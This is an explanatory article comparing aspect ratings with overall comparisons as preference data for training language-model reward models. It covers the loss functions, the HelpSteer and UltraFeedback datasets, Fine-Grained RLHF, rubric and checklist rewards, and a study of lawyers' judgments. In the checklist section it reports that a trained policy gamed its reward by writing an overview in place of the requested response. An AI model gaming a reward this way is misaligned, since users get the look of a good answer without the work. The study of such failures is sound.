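# Rating separate aspects of a response versus judging it as a whole in preference data for language models

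## What raters are asked and how their answers become a reward

Preference data are records of how people, or models standing in for them, judge a language model's responses. Developers use these records to train the model on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a well-paced story. Raters usually either compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, all things considered (an overall comparison), or score each response on several named qualities, such as correctness and verbosity (aspect ratings).

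Developers usually use these labels to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human judgment. They then train the policy, the language model that people will use, to write responses that earn a high reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists among the early examples OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which both date from 2022 and relied on comparisons.

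### One prompt, two procedures

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes the guidelines given to raters, with a short worked example. The prompt gives a paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. Response 1 is "No", and Response 2 is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

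Under the aspect procedure, a rater scores each response from 0 to 4 on five aspects. The guidelines give these scores as the model answer:

| Aspect | "No" | The full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

The bottom two rows describe the response rather than grade it, so a 4 for verbosity means the response is wordy. At least three people rate each response, and two more rate it if their helpfulness scores differ by more than two points. Each final score is the average from the three raters who agree most.

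*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, collected the overall choice. After scoring the aspects, raters chose the better of the two responses and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could declare both responses invalid but could not choose a tie, because the team wanted them to look hard at small differences. Under the guidelines for this step, raters should prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal, so "No" should win here by the smallest margin. The team again kept the three closest answers, averaged them and rounded the result. They excluded pairs that came out at zero from training.

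So the same two responses yield ten numbers under one procedure and a single signed number under the other.

### From a comparison to a reward

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons. The formula dates from 1952 and is a standard tool for ranking sports teams from their match results. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ by the difference between two rewards:

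$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters made become probable. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives "No" a reward of 1.5 and the full sentence 0.5. If the raters chose "No", the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If they had chosen the full sentence, the difference would be −1 and the loss about 1.31, so training would change the two rewards much more.

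Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list the assumptions behind this curve in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better to them. The formula above follows if the difference between a rater's biases for the two responses has a logistic distribution, while a Gaussian distribution gives a model that Thurstone proposed in 1927. People keep the logistic version because it fits a little better and the mathematics is easier.

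Sun and colleagues also note that reward modelling applies the formula to unusually sparse data. In a public chatbot arena, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons each, which is enough to estimate a score for each model. In preference data, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once, which is too little to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model is therefore a neural network that reads the text and predicts a score, based on how similar responses were judged elsewhere in the data.

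The plain loss does not account for how strongly the raters preferred the winner. Two variants do, using a strength $m$ from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Margin Bradley-Terry, from Meta's Llama 2 report, subtracts $m$ from the reward difference inside σ, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap to reach the same loss. Scaled Bradley-Terry, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference, multiplies the whole loss by $m$. With a reward difference of 1 and a strength of 3, the plain loss of 0.31 becomes 2.13 under the margin version and 0.94 under the scaled one. The margin version penalises the model heavily here even though it ranked the pair correctly.

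### From ratings to a reward

A regression reward model has a simpler job: predict the numbers that raters gave. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 version, the network ends in five outputs, one per aspect, and training minimises the squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat{s}_k - s_k\big)^2$$

where $s_k$ is the raters' score on aspect $k$ and $\hat{s}_k$ is the prediction. Take the full sentence, with its scores of 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, and suppose the model predicts 3.4, 3.8, 3.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25. They add up to 0.50, and the loss is 0.10.

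Each response has its own loss here, which doesn't depend on any other response. The output is five numbers, but training the policy requires a single reward. Someone therefore has to choose an aggregation, a rule for combining the five numbers into one, such as a weighted sum.

### What a comparison leaves open

Adding 100 to both rewards in the Bradley-Terry example leaves the difference at 1 and the loss at 0.31. More generally, if $r(x,y)$ fits the data, so does $r(x,y) + f(x)$, for any function $f$ of the prompt $x$. More comparisons of the same kind do not remove this ambiguity. A response with reward 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response with reward 2 on another, which HelpSteer2 gives as an argument for regression. The best Bradley-Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the responses in RewardBench, a public test set for reward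 models, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

How much this matters depends on what happens next. RLHF normally maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible policy under that objective:

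$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding $f(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels, so in theory the shift is harmless. In practice it can cause problems when a pipeline pools rewards from different prompts. A developer who keeps only training examples above a fixed score needs scores that are comparable across prompts. If a developer divides all rewards by their overall standard deviation, the arbitrary shifts inflate that deviation and shrink the informative differences. Raters could in principle determine the shifts by comparing responses to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

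The sources disagree about whether the size of the gaps between rewards matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. That is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for the training objective above. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1, the best policy writes the better response about 73% of the time. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking the same but raises that figure to 88%. Lamparth and colleagues conclude more generally that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

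A comparison also doesn't record why the rater chose one response over the other. "No" may have beaten the full sentence because it was shorter or because it obeyed the yes-or-no instruction more literally, but the label is the same either way. The reward model must infer which feature mattered from thousands of other pairs. If longer responses win more often in the data, the model can learn to favor them beyond what their content justifies, which is called length bias.

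### What a rating leaves open

Rewards learned from ratings can't be shifted by an arbitrary constant, because the scale defines 0 as useless and 4 as the best possible. But raters may use the scale differently. A strict rater might give our two responses 3 and 2 for helpfulness, while a generous one gives them 4 and 3. They agree about which is better and by how much, but a regression model still has to treat their scores as different targets. If the strict rater happened to label mostly medical prompts, the model would learn that medical answers are worse. Comparisons avoid this problem in the model that Sun and colleagues set out, because a bias that raises both responses' scores equally cancels out of the difference.

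Training and guidelines can reduce disagreement between raters. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness started at a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.465, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified edge cases, checked the work and removed unreliable raters. Some of that rise came from selection, because the team also kept only the three scores that agreed best.

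A five-point scale is also coarse, so two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is better. Wang and colleagues found that raters showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Comparisons still have some of the scale problem when raters also report how strongly they prefer a response, because people have to learn how to use options such as "much better". Raw agreement on the seven-option choice in HelpSteer2-Preference was only 0.489, hardly better than for the early helpfulness ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels from one vendor's raters cluster around "better" in either direction, while those from another vendor's raters cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently or that the second group had easier prompts.

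Aspect ratings also do not determine how much each aspect should count. The scores above show that the full sentence is wordier and slightly less helpful, but not how much helpfulness a reader would trade for brevity. In an overall comparison, the rater makes that tradeoff without stating it, whereas with aspect ratings the developer makes it afterwards and can adjust it using the separate scores. This makes steerability relevant, meaning how well a chosen quality can be raised or lowered on request without unwanted changes in others.

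### Two choices that look like one

Collecting preference data involves deciding whether to ask raters for one judgment or several, and whether each judgment should score one response or compare two. Arguments about "ratings versus preferences" tend to conflate these decisions, but raters can compare responses on several aspects without scoring them. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of preference strength, describes the MultiPref dataset, in which raters compare two responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs has four sets of labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

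| | Score for one response | Comparison of two responses |
|---|---|---|
| **One judgment** | The helpfulness score from HelpSteer2 on its own, which Wang and colleagues used to train one of their regression models | HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues: one overall choice for each of 40,476 pairs |
| **Several judgments** | HelpSteer2, by Wang and colleagues: five scores from 0 to 4 for each response | MultiPref, as described in *ResponseRank*: separate preferences on three aspects |

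HelpSteer2, in the top-left cell, fits its category least well. In a pure case, raters would see one response and give it one score. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", but the same raters also scored four other aspects, and they rated the two responses one after the other so that the scores would be calibrated against each other.

Rubrics mostly belong in the bottom-left cell. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, against which a rater or a model scores a response. For a request to plan a five-day surfing trip to Portugal, the criteria might be that the response contains an itinerary and that the itinerary covers five days, stays in Portugal and includes a lot of surfing.

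The training loss is another choice, and it doesn't have to match the type of label collected. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored responses on four aspects. Other researchers later converted these scores into comparisons by averaging the four scores for each response and pairing the top response, as the winner, with a random one of the rest. A reward model trained on those pairs uses the Bradley-Terry loss, even though the labels were derived from aspect ratings.

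Many studies change several of these things at once. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues compare a regression model trained on five aspects with the same base model trained on HH-RLHF's overall comparisons. This moves from the bottom-left cell to the top-right and also changes the prompts, responses and raters, so a difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one change. The experiments in HelpSteer2-Preference are better controlled. Training on helpfulness alone instead of all five aspects changes only the number of judgments, and training on the overall choice instead of the helpfulness score changes the form of the judgment but keeps the same prompts and responses. However, the raters made their overall choice right after giving each response five scores, which may well have influenced that choice.

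## The case for rating each aspect separately

People who favour aspect ratings object that an overall comparison records too little. In *HelpSteer*, which presents the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) call learning from unexplained preferences intellectually unsatisfying and wasteful of data and computing power. They expect separate scores for correctness and verbosity to reduce length bias, because the scores show whether a preferred answer was more accurate or merely longer.

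Raters should also agree more easily on narrow questions. One answer may contain a false date, while another repeats itself and leaves out half of what the user wanted. Two careful raters can spot the same faults and still choose different winners because they weigh the faults differently. They are much less likely to disagree about whether the date is false. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people struggled to compare long texts reliably when the texts mixed several kinds of error.

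A comparison labels each response only as a whole. If a 100-word answer loses because of one false sentence, the model has to learn from many other examples which words caused the loss. A rater who marks the false sentence provides that information directly.

Finally, aspect scores are easier to audit than overall preferences. A second person can check a low correctness score by looking up the facts, but has little evidence for checking whether someone was right to prefer one answer overall. If a trained policy pads its answers, a developer can look for the score that rewarded the padding. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, similarly present lists of explicit criteria as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models.

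### Marking errors in long answers

Wu and colleagues tested these ideas with a method called Fine-Grained RLHF. In their main task, a model receives an ambiguous factual question and some Wikipedia passages, and writes an answer with enough background to make sense of it. They trained T5-large, a fairly small language model from Google, on 1,000 answers written by people. They then sampled its answers to about 2,850 more questions and paid workers to mark the errors.

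| Error type | Length of text it applies to | Output of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | +1 for no error, −1 for an error |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | One sentence | +1 for no error, −1 for an error |
| Missing information | The whole response | One number, higher for a more complete response |

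Workers did not check the facts in any text they had already marked as irrelevant, repeated or incoherent. They also listed the passage sentences that contained the missing information and rewrote the answer to fix its faults. To measure agreement, Wu and colleagues had two workers label the same 300 answers. The workers seldom marked exactly the same text, but they agreed on whether part of a sentence contained irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether information was missing in 85%.

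The same group of workers also supplied overall preferences. They saw four answers to each question and judged all six pairs, with ties allowed. They were asked to consider every error they could find but did not have to mark any. Each job took about 6 minutes and paid about $1.65 per question.

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per error type, and a fourth on the overall preferences. During reinforcement learning, the three error models jointly give the policy a reward for each token (a word or piece of a word):

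$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is everything before it. $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. $R_k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments, and segment $j$ ends at position $T_j^k$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each reward arrives at the end of the segment it scores. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token of the response.

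Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence, that water takes longer to boil there, is relevant but false. Its second sentence, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is relevant and true. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, the first sentence scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The response then gets another 0.3 for completeness. The preference-based model in the same example gives a single reward of −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence was false. Developers can change the weights to get a different kind of answer.

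The results favour the new method. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of test pairs, while the overall-preference model did so in 57.2%, not much better than chance. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective than judgments about one kind of fault. The other two models, which classify text instead of ranking pairs, were 69.6% accurate for relevance and 77.8% for facts.

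People then judged the trained policies on 200 test questions. The policy trained with Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer relevance and factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Training on overall preferences had reduced factual errors compared with the starting model but made irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text more common. Raters found the Fine-Grained RLHF answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in 71%. When they compared overall quality, they preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's answer in 24.5%, and called 45% a tie.

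### What caused the gains

Wu and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, on prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. They used an existing toxicity detector, the Perspective API, to compute rewards in two ways. One policy received 1 minus the toxicity of its whole response. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused, and negative if toxicity rose.

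For each prompt, the team sampled four responses and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per response, and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. Rewarding each sentence also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent.

This is a large improvement, but toxicity is the only aspect involved. Write $T$ for the toxicity score and $y_{1:j}$ for the first $j$ sentences of a response with $n$ sentences. Adding up the sentence rewards gives

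$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[T(y_{1:j-1}) - T(y_{1:j})\big] = T(\varnothing) - T(y)$$

where $T(\varnothing)$ is the score before the response begins. If toxicity starts at 0 and goes to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 over three sentences, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. The single reward would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two totals differ by 1 for every response that starts from 0, so both schemes rank those responses identically. What the sentence rewards add is timing: the policy learns where the toxicity rose. The experiment therefore shows the value of frequent rewards and says nothing about separate aspects.

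The question-answering experiment changed two things at once. It replaced one overall judgment with separate scores for three error types, and it gave rewards throughout the response instead of only at the end. Wu and colleagues do not report a version with three aspect scores given only at the end, which would have separated the two effects. Given how much frequent rewards helped with toxicity, they could account for a good part of the improvement here too.

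The 70.9% figure is also weaker evidence for aspect ratings than it looks, because Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as for the overall-preference model. They chose comparisons because earlier research had found them more reliable than error classification for judging a whole text. At most, the result shows that a comparison on one aspect is easier to learn than an overall comparison, not that ratings are better than comparisons.

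Even that is uncertain, since people did not make the completeness comparisons. The team matched each worker's corrected answer and four sampled answers to sentences in the Wikipedia passages, then used the overlap to decide which sampled answers were more complete. This produced 6,821 training pairs. The overall-preference model learned from 14,981 human choices, and each model was tested on its own kind of label. An automatic rule is more consistent than people are, so the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% is probably partly due to the completeness labels being easier to predict. Still, the preference model had more than twice as many pairs and could barely predict its raters' choices, which suggests that those choices were noisy.

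Wu and colleagues write that workers agreed more often on each error type than on the overall comparisons, but they give no figure for the comparisons, so the size of the difference is unknown. The percentages for the error types also include some agreement that would occur by chance. Workers marked 75% of answers as incomplete, so two people who did this at random at the same rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The observed 85% is well above that, but less impressive than it would be if chance agreement were low.

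Fine-Grained RLHF's labels cost about the same as comparisons per question, but more per answer. In 6 minutes, one worker marked and corrected a single answer, while another read four answers and made six choices between them. A developer who wants labels on as many different answers as possible gets more from comparisons. Fine-Grained RLHF gets more detail about each answer for the same money, and the results suggest that this was at least not a bad trade for this task.

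The two policies are close in the overall judgment, where the percentages correspond to 61 wins, 49 losses and 90 ties for Fine-Grained RLHF on 200 questions. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this wide among the 110 decided cases would occur nearly 30% of the time. The safer conclusion is that Fine-Grained RLHF did no worse overall, which is still notable because its reward models were not trained on overall preferences. Its advantage on completeness, 39 wins to 19, is harder to attribute to chance.

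### Three general-purpose datasets

Wu and colleagues designed their error types for one task and acknowledge that other tasks would need different ones. HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback each use a fixed set of aspects for almost any request.

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues collected 10,459 prompts, about half from the data vendor Scale AI and half from templates. They gave extra weight to tasks that involve a reference text, such as summarising and rewriting, because models trained on an earlier volunteer dataset did poorly on them. An NVIDIA model generated four responses to each prompt, and raters scored each response without comparing it to the others. Wang and colleagues argue that this method scales better than comparison. Ten responses need ten sets of ratings, but comparing every pair would take 45 judgments. Raters had to pass an English assessment and a test on 35 sample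 responses, and at least two people reviewed each annotation.

Wang and colleagues changed much of this for HelpSteer2. Over 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and about 29% of the samples had several turns. The team removed prompts that contained code or were in languages other than English, because their raters were not equipped to judge them. The two responses to each prompt always came from different sources. Each response had several raters instead of one, because the team had found in early trials that agreement between raters mattered a lot for training. They also dropped samples where helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. The vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

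Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, replaced the human raters with GPT-4. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a similar writing style would appear in both good and bad responses and a reward model could not rely on style alone. Four measures were meant to make the scores more reliable:

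- GPT-4 scored four aspects instead of overall quality.
- It followed a written description of each score from 1 to 5.
- It saw all four responses together.
- It had to write a reason for each score.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aspects** | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
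| **Scale** | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| **Raters** | About 200 people in the US | About 1,000 people in the US | GPT-4 |
| **Responses** | 37,120 | 21,362 | 255,864 |
| **Verbosity aspect** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Safety aspect** | No | No | No |

UltraFeedback is by far the largest of these datasets, but its scores depend on GPT-4's judgment. In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that such scores were hard to trust unless people checked them afterwards, and that OpenAI's terms forbade using GPT-4's output to develop competing models.

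The choice of aspects limits what a developer can learn from the scores. UltraFeedback has no verbosity aspect, so if GPT-4 gives longer responses higher marks for helpfulness, no separate score shows it. None of the three datasets has a safety aspect. HelpSteer2's raters were instructed to flag harmful content but not to score it, so a developer who wants to weigh safety against helpfulness needs other data.

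HelpSteer2 also provides a test of the claim that narrower questions are easier to agree on. Here are the weighted Cohen's kappas for all five aspects:

| Aspect | Initial collection | After changes to guidelines and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 |

Helpfulness is the broadest question here, yet correctness was the only aspect on which raters agreed more, and the difference was slight. This is partly because kappa, the measure of agreement, tends to be low when nearly every response gets the same score. Most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and complexity and verbosity scores also varied less than helpfulness scores. But I doubt that this fully explains the result.

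A narrow question can still be vague. Two people rating how complex a response is from 0 to 4 can reasonably draw the lines between scores in different places. Asking whether a sentence contradicts a given passage is both narrow and concrete.

Cui and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by training two versions of a reward model that differed only in the scores taken from UltraFeedback. One used the average of the four aspect scores, and the other used a single overall score that GPT-4 gave while writing a critique. On WebGPT, a set of human judgments about answers to questions, the aspect version was right 65.2% of the time and the overall version 62.0%. On three other test sets, the versions were within one percentage point of each other. Cui and colleagues note that the WebGPT result could also be due to GPT-4 seeing all four responses together when it scored the aspects,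 but only one at a time when it gave overall scores. The advantage may therefore come from seeing the alternatives, which a judge comparing whole responses would also see.

### Criteria written for one prompt

More recent work still asks separate questions but doesn't use the same list for every prompt. Correctness means something different for a drug dose than for a film recommendation. The rater has to know what a correct answer would contain, which a rubric written for the prompt can specify.

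Gunjal and colleagues give an example from medicine. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the body, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. In the rubric, using the right formula and recommending about 150 are essential, explaining why the first dose is only partial is important, and noting how severe the acidosis is is optional. A "pitfall" item covers failing to mention the danger of overcorrection. Someone with no medical training could check most of these items but would struggle to score the response's correctness from 0 to 4.

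Gunjal and colleagues see rubrics as a middle ground between checking answers with a program and using reward models trained on preferences. Programs can check answers in mathematics and coding but not in most other areas, while the reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that rubrics are useful even where a program can check the final answer, because a right-or-wrong reward ignores the quality of the reasoning.

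Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Training with rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 31% over training with a judge that scores each response from 1 to 10. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria.

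However, another model had written those rubrics with a reference answer in view, which the simple judge did not have. A smaller experiment on 1,000 held-out conversations helps to separate the two advantages:

| | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge without a rubric** | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| **Judge with a rubric** | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Either a rubric or a reference answer adds about 8 points on its own. Adding the rubric to the reference answer gains another 4.2 points, only about a third of the 12 points between the simplest method and the best one. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them. In all of these rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single overall score, so the method does not fully separate the aspects.

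*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scoring responses with the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge gave each response one overall score from 0 to 100, scored it from 1 to 5 on each of the four fixed UltraFeedback aspects, or scored it on every item of a checklist written for that prompt.

To write a checklist, the 72B model read responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail, with a weight for each. The judge scored each item 25 times and averaged the results. If a short program could check an item, such as whether a certain word appears, the program's result counted too. The team then used the total scores to pick a better and a worse response to each prompt, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate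 reward model.

| Scores used for training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Checklist for each prompt | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks measure how well a model follows specific instructions, and the last two measure how often its answers to general requests beat those of another model. Checklists improved on the starting model on all five and came first on four. The four fixed aspects beat the single overall score on three benchmarks and lost to it on two. On this evidence, splitting a judgment into parts helps reliably when the questions fit the prompt, but not when the aspects are standard ones.

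In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a short greeting. When the judge gave overall scores, it rated both a good translation and a string of fragments in several languages 100 out of 100. With the checklist, which asks whether the translation is accurate and complete, the same judge gave the good translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

The experiment gave checklists some other advantages. They used many more calls to the judge, and scoring all 130,000 prompts took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. The checking programs also helped, but they don't explain the whole result. On a stricter FollowBench measure, which counts only responses that satisfy every constraint, the starting model scored 71.4, checklists without programs 73.8, and checklists with programs 75.3.

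Results also depend heavily on the quality of the questions. When the 72B model wrote checklists from the prompt alone, without seeing responses, the trained policy improved on InFoBench but fell slightly below the starting model on IFEval and FollowBench. Checklists also don't cover everything. Training with Skywork, a reward model that returns a single score, gave a better result on AlpacaEval than checklists did (41.5 against 37.1), although it made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Checklist scores picked the preferred response in only 71.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and the team warns against using checklists as a substitute for safety training.

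In early runs, the policy also sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently because this scored well on the checklist items. To fix this, the team added the same broad requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response should address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a style that suits the context.

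## The case for one overall comparison

Supporters of overall comparisons think any list of qualities will have gaps like the one the checklist team had to fill. Experts often recognise good work by features they could not have listed beforehand. A lawyer, for example, may find one brief more persuasive than another well before she can explain why.

Supporters also argue that people are better at comparing two responses than at scoring one on its own, and that a single choice takes less time than a set of scores. With an overall comparison, nobody has to decide in advance how much each quality should count.

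Wang and colleagues' rater guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference include a good example of this last argument. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other gets the date and the city right but names England. The first response has two errors and the second has one, yet the first is clearly better because the user wanted to know the winner. Most raters would see this at once, but a rubric produces this ranking only if its author thought to give the winner more weight than the date and the city combined.

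### From psychology to exam marking

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the argument about telling things apart a mathematical form in 1927. Someone holding a stone in each hand can usually tell which is heavier, but would struggle to give either weight in grams. In his model, the Gaussian counterpart of Bradley-Terry, perceptions vary a little, so the share of people who choose A over B shows how far apart the two are:

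$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma_{AB}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average perceived values, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceptions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 69% of judges choose A, then A lies about half a standard deviation above B, and if 84% choose A, the gap is about one standard deviation. With enough comparisons, a researcher can place many objects on one scale even though no judge gave any of them a number.

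In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) applies this method to students' work. He says marking is little more than two centuries old, and universities introduced it mainly to cope with a growing number of graduates during the industrial revolution. He assumes that examiners before then judged each piece of work as a whole, and he thinks people who use exam results still expect them to reflect that kind of judgment.

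Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays, with 23 teachers and examiners as judges. Comparing every pair would have taken 158,766 judgments, so software used earlier results to choose informative pairs. The final ranking had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, although later simulations suggested that choosing pairs this way inflates the figure.

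Pollitt's main complaint about marking concerned validity rather than reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt recount his 2004 argument that adding up many small judgments tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity. Examiners may agree closely on a total that doesn't measure what the exam was meant to test. But the same can happen with comparisons, since judges who all favour long essays would produce a very reliable ranking by length.

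### A test with practising lawyers

To test the validity of comparisons and rubric scores, researchers need to know which response is better without relying on either method. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* that court outcomes would not work for legal writing, since a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge. Instead, they had a model write documents at three intended levels of quality, then checked which method came closer to the intended order.

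Their 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of 100 legal tasks from the company Harvey. One task asks for counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another for an explanation of when a company's warrants expire. Experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Under these rubrics, responses gain points for structure, style and substance, and lose points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

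Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the documents, using instructions that named six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. For each document, the instructions set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The team generated 50 versions at each level for every task. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred an excellent document to a good one 69 times out of 100, and a good one to an intermediate one 67 times. Some other ways of varying quality led to agreement of up to 90%, but the team chose subtler differences so that the comparisons would not be too easy.

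The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task, so their scores could not influence their comparisons of the same documents, as scores may have done in HelpSteer2-Preference. In total, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

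| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank correlation with the intended order** | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| **Win rate of the intended better document** | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| **Tasks that ranked good above intermediate** | 93% | 60% |
| **Tasks that ranked excellent above good** | 83% | 53% |
| **Tasks that ranked excellent above intermediate** | 97% | 57% |
| **Median time per judgment** | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

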